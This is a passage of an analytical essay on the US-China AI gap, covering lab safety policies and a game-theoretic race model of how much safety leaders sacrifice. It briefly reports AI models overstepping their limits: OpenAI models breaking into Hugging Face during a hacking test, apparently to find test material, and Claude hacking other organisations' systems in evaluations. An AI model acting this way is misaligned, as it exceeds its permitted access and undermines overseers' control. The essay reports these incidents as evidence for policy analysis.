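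China did not sign the Paris Call of 9 November, in which six countries and ten companies promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to The Next Web, so China's absence is weak evidence that it is less willing to cooperate than the United States. 青原 objects to small groups of countries that bypass the United Nations, which would be one reason for China to stay out.

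### Safety rules and practice at the labs

Many leading AI companies have a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in China and in two American states.

| | China | California and New York |
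|---|---|---|
| Before release | Providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion must register the model and pass a security assessment | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Main concerns | Political content, discrimination, users' rights, reliability | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Policy on catastrophic risks | Voluntary | Required |
| Incidents | Guidelines recommend monitoring and an emergency plan | Developers must report within 24 hours (California, for imminent danger to life) or 72 hours (New York) |

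China therefore checks more before a model goes on sale, while the two states demand more on catastrophic risk. Chinese officials also recognise that risk. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and an official but non-binding framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its newest version includes a warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own development (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

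Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a detailed policy for other developers to copy. Under the policy, a developer adds safeguards and oversight when a model nears a "yellow line", and may have to stop developing or releasing a model that crosses a "red line".

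Outsiders can check little of this. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack or copy themselves, but has not published the results. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. That would save them a lot of effort, but only if American labs do the research, publish it and find methods that also work on Chinese models.

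Moonshot gave up some capability for safety when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five sixths of the improvement. Even without this material, the model roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks.

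The filter doubled the share of hacking tasks that failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real drawback for a company that sells its models on their scores. But filtering suits an open-weight model. Anthropic can leave a dangerous skill in Claude because it can refuse harmful requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Moonshot loses that control once someone has downloaded the weights, so it has more reason to remove the skill first, though a determined user could train it back in.

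American labs publish more about safety than Chinese labs, but their policies have not prevented serious failures. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, for which the company had lowered their safety limits. They were apparently looking for material about the test. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had hacked into other organisations' systems. The public knows about these cases because the companies disclosed them. A shorter list of Chinese incidents could mean safer models, weaker models or less disclosure, which is why the planned disclosure rule matters.

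### A model of a race

In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety a developer will give up to win. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

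score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

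Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, and success is worth 1, so this option is worth about s − Δ.

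Overtaking is the better option for the follower if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as e. With any more caution, the follower would find it worthwhile to take the risk and win.

With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 25%, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the leader's safety to 50%. The two readings of China's aims imply different levels of enmity. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI in its factories and hospitals, an American success harms it less, and American labs can be more cautious. If it believes that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy, even a fairly long lead allows little safety.

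### Why knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous

Now suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If all n teams choose the same safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance at

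s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. A large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners, which makes everyone more careful.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four cases.

| Teams | μ | e | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
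|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut corners, because the extra chance of winning never outweighs the extra risk. Information about capabilities gives it a reason. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, the stronger team assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses 95% safety. If it learns that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it chooses only 10%.

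Learning that its rival is far behind can also lead a team to choose more safety. When the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger team chooses 45% safety if it knows only its own capability and 80% if it also knows its rival's. In the third row of the table, where capability matters less and enmity is moderate, full information is safer on average than private information. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in all four rows.

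Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers have since learned a good deal about their rivals from leaderboards, government evaluations and published weights. News reports that exaggerate how close the follower is could also do harm if the leader believes them, because it would cut back on safety to compete with a rival that is further behind than it thinks.

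### Putting months into the model

In the model, complete safety lowers a team's score by 1, so a lead is measured relative to that loss. If complete precautions would delay a lab by T months and its lead is L months, the formula for the leader's safety becomes s = L/(eT), where e is enmity. The table shows s when enmity is 1.

| Lead | Complete precautions cost 3 months | They cost 6 months | They cost 12 months |
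|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 months | 100% | 83% | 42% |
| 7 months | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 9 months | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Most estimates of China's lag fall within the range of these rows. If thorough precautions take three months, it makes no difference to safety whether the lag is four months or eight. If they take a year, each month of lead adds about eight percentage points. Nobody has measured how long precautions take, and for superintelligence nobody knows what complete precautions would be. The percentages are too crude to be forecasts, but they show that the size of the gap matters only relative to the time precautions take.

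### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. It assumes that enmity is the same between all teams, that information is either perfect or absent, and that the teams choose once instead of reacting to each other over time.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised two further points in *ai arms race*. One was that some safety work also makes a system more useful, so a team that skips it may fall behind. For example, a company will not give much responsibility to an agent that deletes its files. The other was that a government regulator could change the teams' choices. A regulator with power over every team could require high safety, but no regulator has power over both American and Chinese labs.

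The model also assumes that second place is worth little, because whoever builds powerful AI first wins everything. Sheehan thinks the pressure on each country to keep going is real but doubts that superintelligence would give either one a "decisive strategic advantage". He says nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear arsenal. If they are right, e is lower than many people in Washington assume.

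Another problem is treating each country as one team. The leader's safety depends on its nearest rival, and the nearest rival to an American lab is usually another American lab. In November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. With several rivals, the leader has to keep s below Δ/e for each of them, so the smallest ratio sets the limit. Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind with enmity of 1, and an American lab is half a month behind with enmity of 0.2. The ratios are 7 and 2.5, so the American rival sets the limit, and changing China's lag by a month or two would not affect it. The gap between the countries would matter much more if American labs agreed to stop racing each other.

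Finally, in this model the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's. The more Chinese labs rely on American models and research, the weaker the second step of the argument Thompson describes.

### The gap as an argument against regulation

News of Kimi K3 reached Washington during a debate about rules for frontier models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* describes the response of David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

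A narrow gap makes delay riskier, so the argument has some force, but how much depends on what a rule delays. A test before release holds up sales, but the lab can keep training its next model. Anthropic, for example, did not lose its lead while it held back Claude Mythos Preview. Long delays would eventually hurt the lab, because sales help pay for training. Sacks's complaint is stronger against a ban on data centres, which reduces the computing power available for training.

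Sacks had also argued for light regulation for years, including when most people thought China was much further behind. If he would favor the same policy whether the gap was wide or narrow, the size of the gap isn't a reason for it. Anyone who argues for light regulation because the gap is narrow should accept stricter rules when it widens, as it did on Epoch AI's index in November.

Axios points out that American regulators can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights, which is a difficulty for both sides. If a Chinese open-weight model reaches a dangerous capability six months after an American one, an American rule delays public exposure to that capability by at most about six months. The delay is still useful if people spend it fixing software or preparing defences. A narrower gap shortens the delay, which weakens the case for rules that bind only American companies and strengthens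 the case for rules that bind both countries.

### The gap as an argument for tighter controls

Others concluded from K3 that Washington should make it harder for China to catch up. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, says the options under discussion include limits on access to American frontier models and on the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. American AI companies want the government to act against distillation. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, thinks such action is reasonable but difficult, because large-scale copying is hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

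The size of the gap alone can't show whether export controls work, because that depends on how far behind China would have been without them, which no benchmark measures. Supporters can cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls are succeeding and should stay, or a narrow one as evidence that they have too many loopholes and need tightening. Opponents can use the same facts to argue that controls are unnecessary or have failed. In his April testimony, Chan recommended keeping controls for selected purposes while putting most effort into America's own progress.

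In the race model, a longer lead makes the leader safer if enmity stays the same. But controls can increase enmity. 青原 accuses "individual countries" of splitting the world's AI supply chain and eroding trust between major powers. If tighter controls lengthen the lead from six months to nine and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the ratio of lead to enmity stays at 12 and the leader is no safer. A longer lead also improves safety only if American labs spend the extra time on precautions. They do in the race model, but a company could instead use the time to earn more money or build its next AI model sooner.

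Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports the most extreme proposal, which is to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. A gap of a few months doesn't come close to justifying that. Anyone defending it would have to show that AGI is near, that coming second would be disastrous and that the strikes would not start a larger war. Strikes also could not destroy models that people around the world have already downloaded.

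### The gap as an argument for an agreement

Thorbecke draws the opposite conclusion and wants both countries to slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks people should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but not use them as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

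In the race model, an agreement can benefit both teams. If both take complete precautions, both scores fall by 1, the leader still wins and there is no disaster. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, this doubles each team's expected value compared with racing, from 0.5 to 1 for the leader and from 0.25 to 0.5 for the follower. With enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing in either case, so it has no reason to sign. Willingness to agree therefore depends more on enmity than on the size of the gap.

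A narrow gap makes the race dangerous, and it also makes an agreement harder to enforce. Once both teams have promised complete safety, the follower can win by secretly cutting its safety by slightly more than the leader's lead, Δ. It is tempted to do this whenever Δ is smaller than e. If the lead is 0.25, the follower has to cut its precautions by about a quarter, which inspectors might notice. It has to cut them by only about a twentieth if the lead is 0.05, so inspectors have to catch a smaller violation.

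Wang told reporters that no company or country could solve AI safety alone, and called for cooperation on security flaws, early warnings and incident response, according to 东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026). He also said a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international incident. Such cooperation is easier for both sides than a slowdown, and neither has to trust the other's statements about training.

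Sharing incident reports could still reveal capabilities, which is a danger in the race model. When OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in, it revealed to every rival what its unreleased model could do. But labs already learn much of this from each other's products and published tests, so the extra risk is probably small. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.
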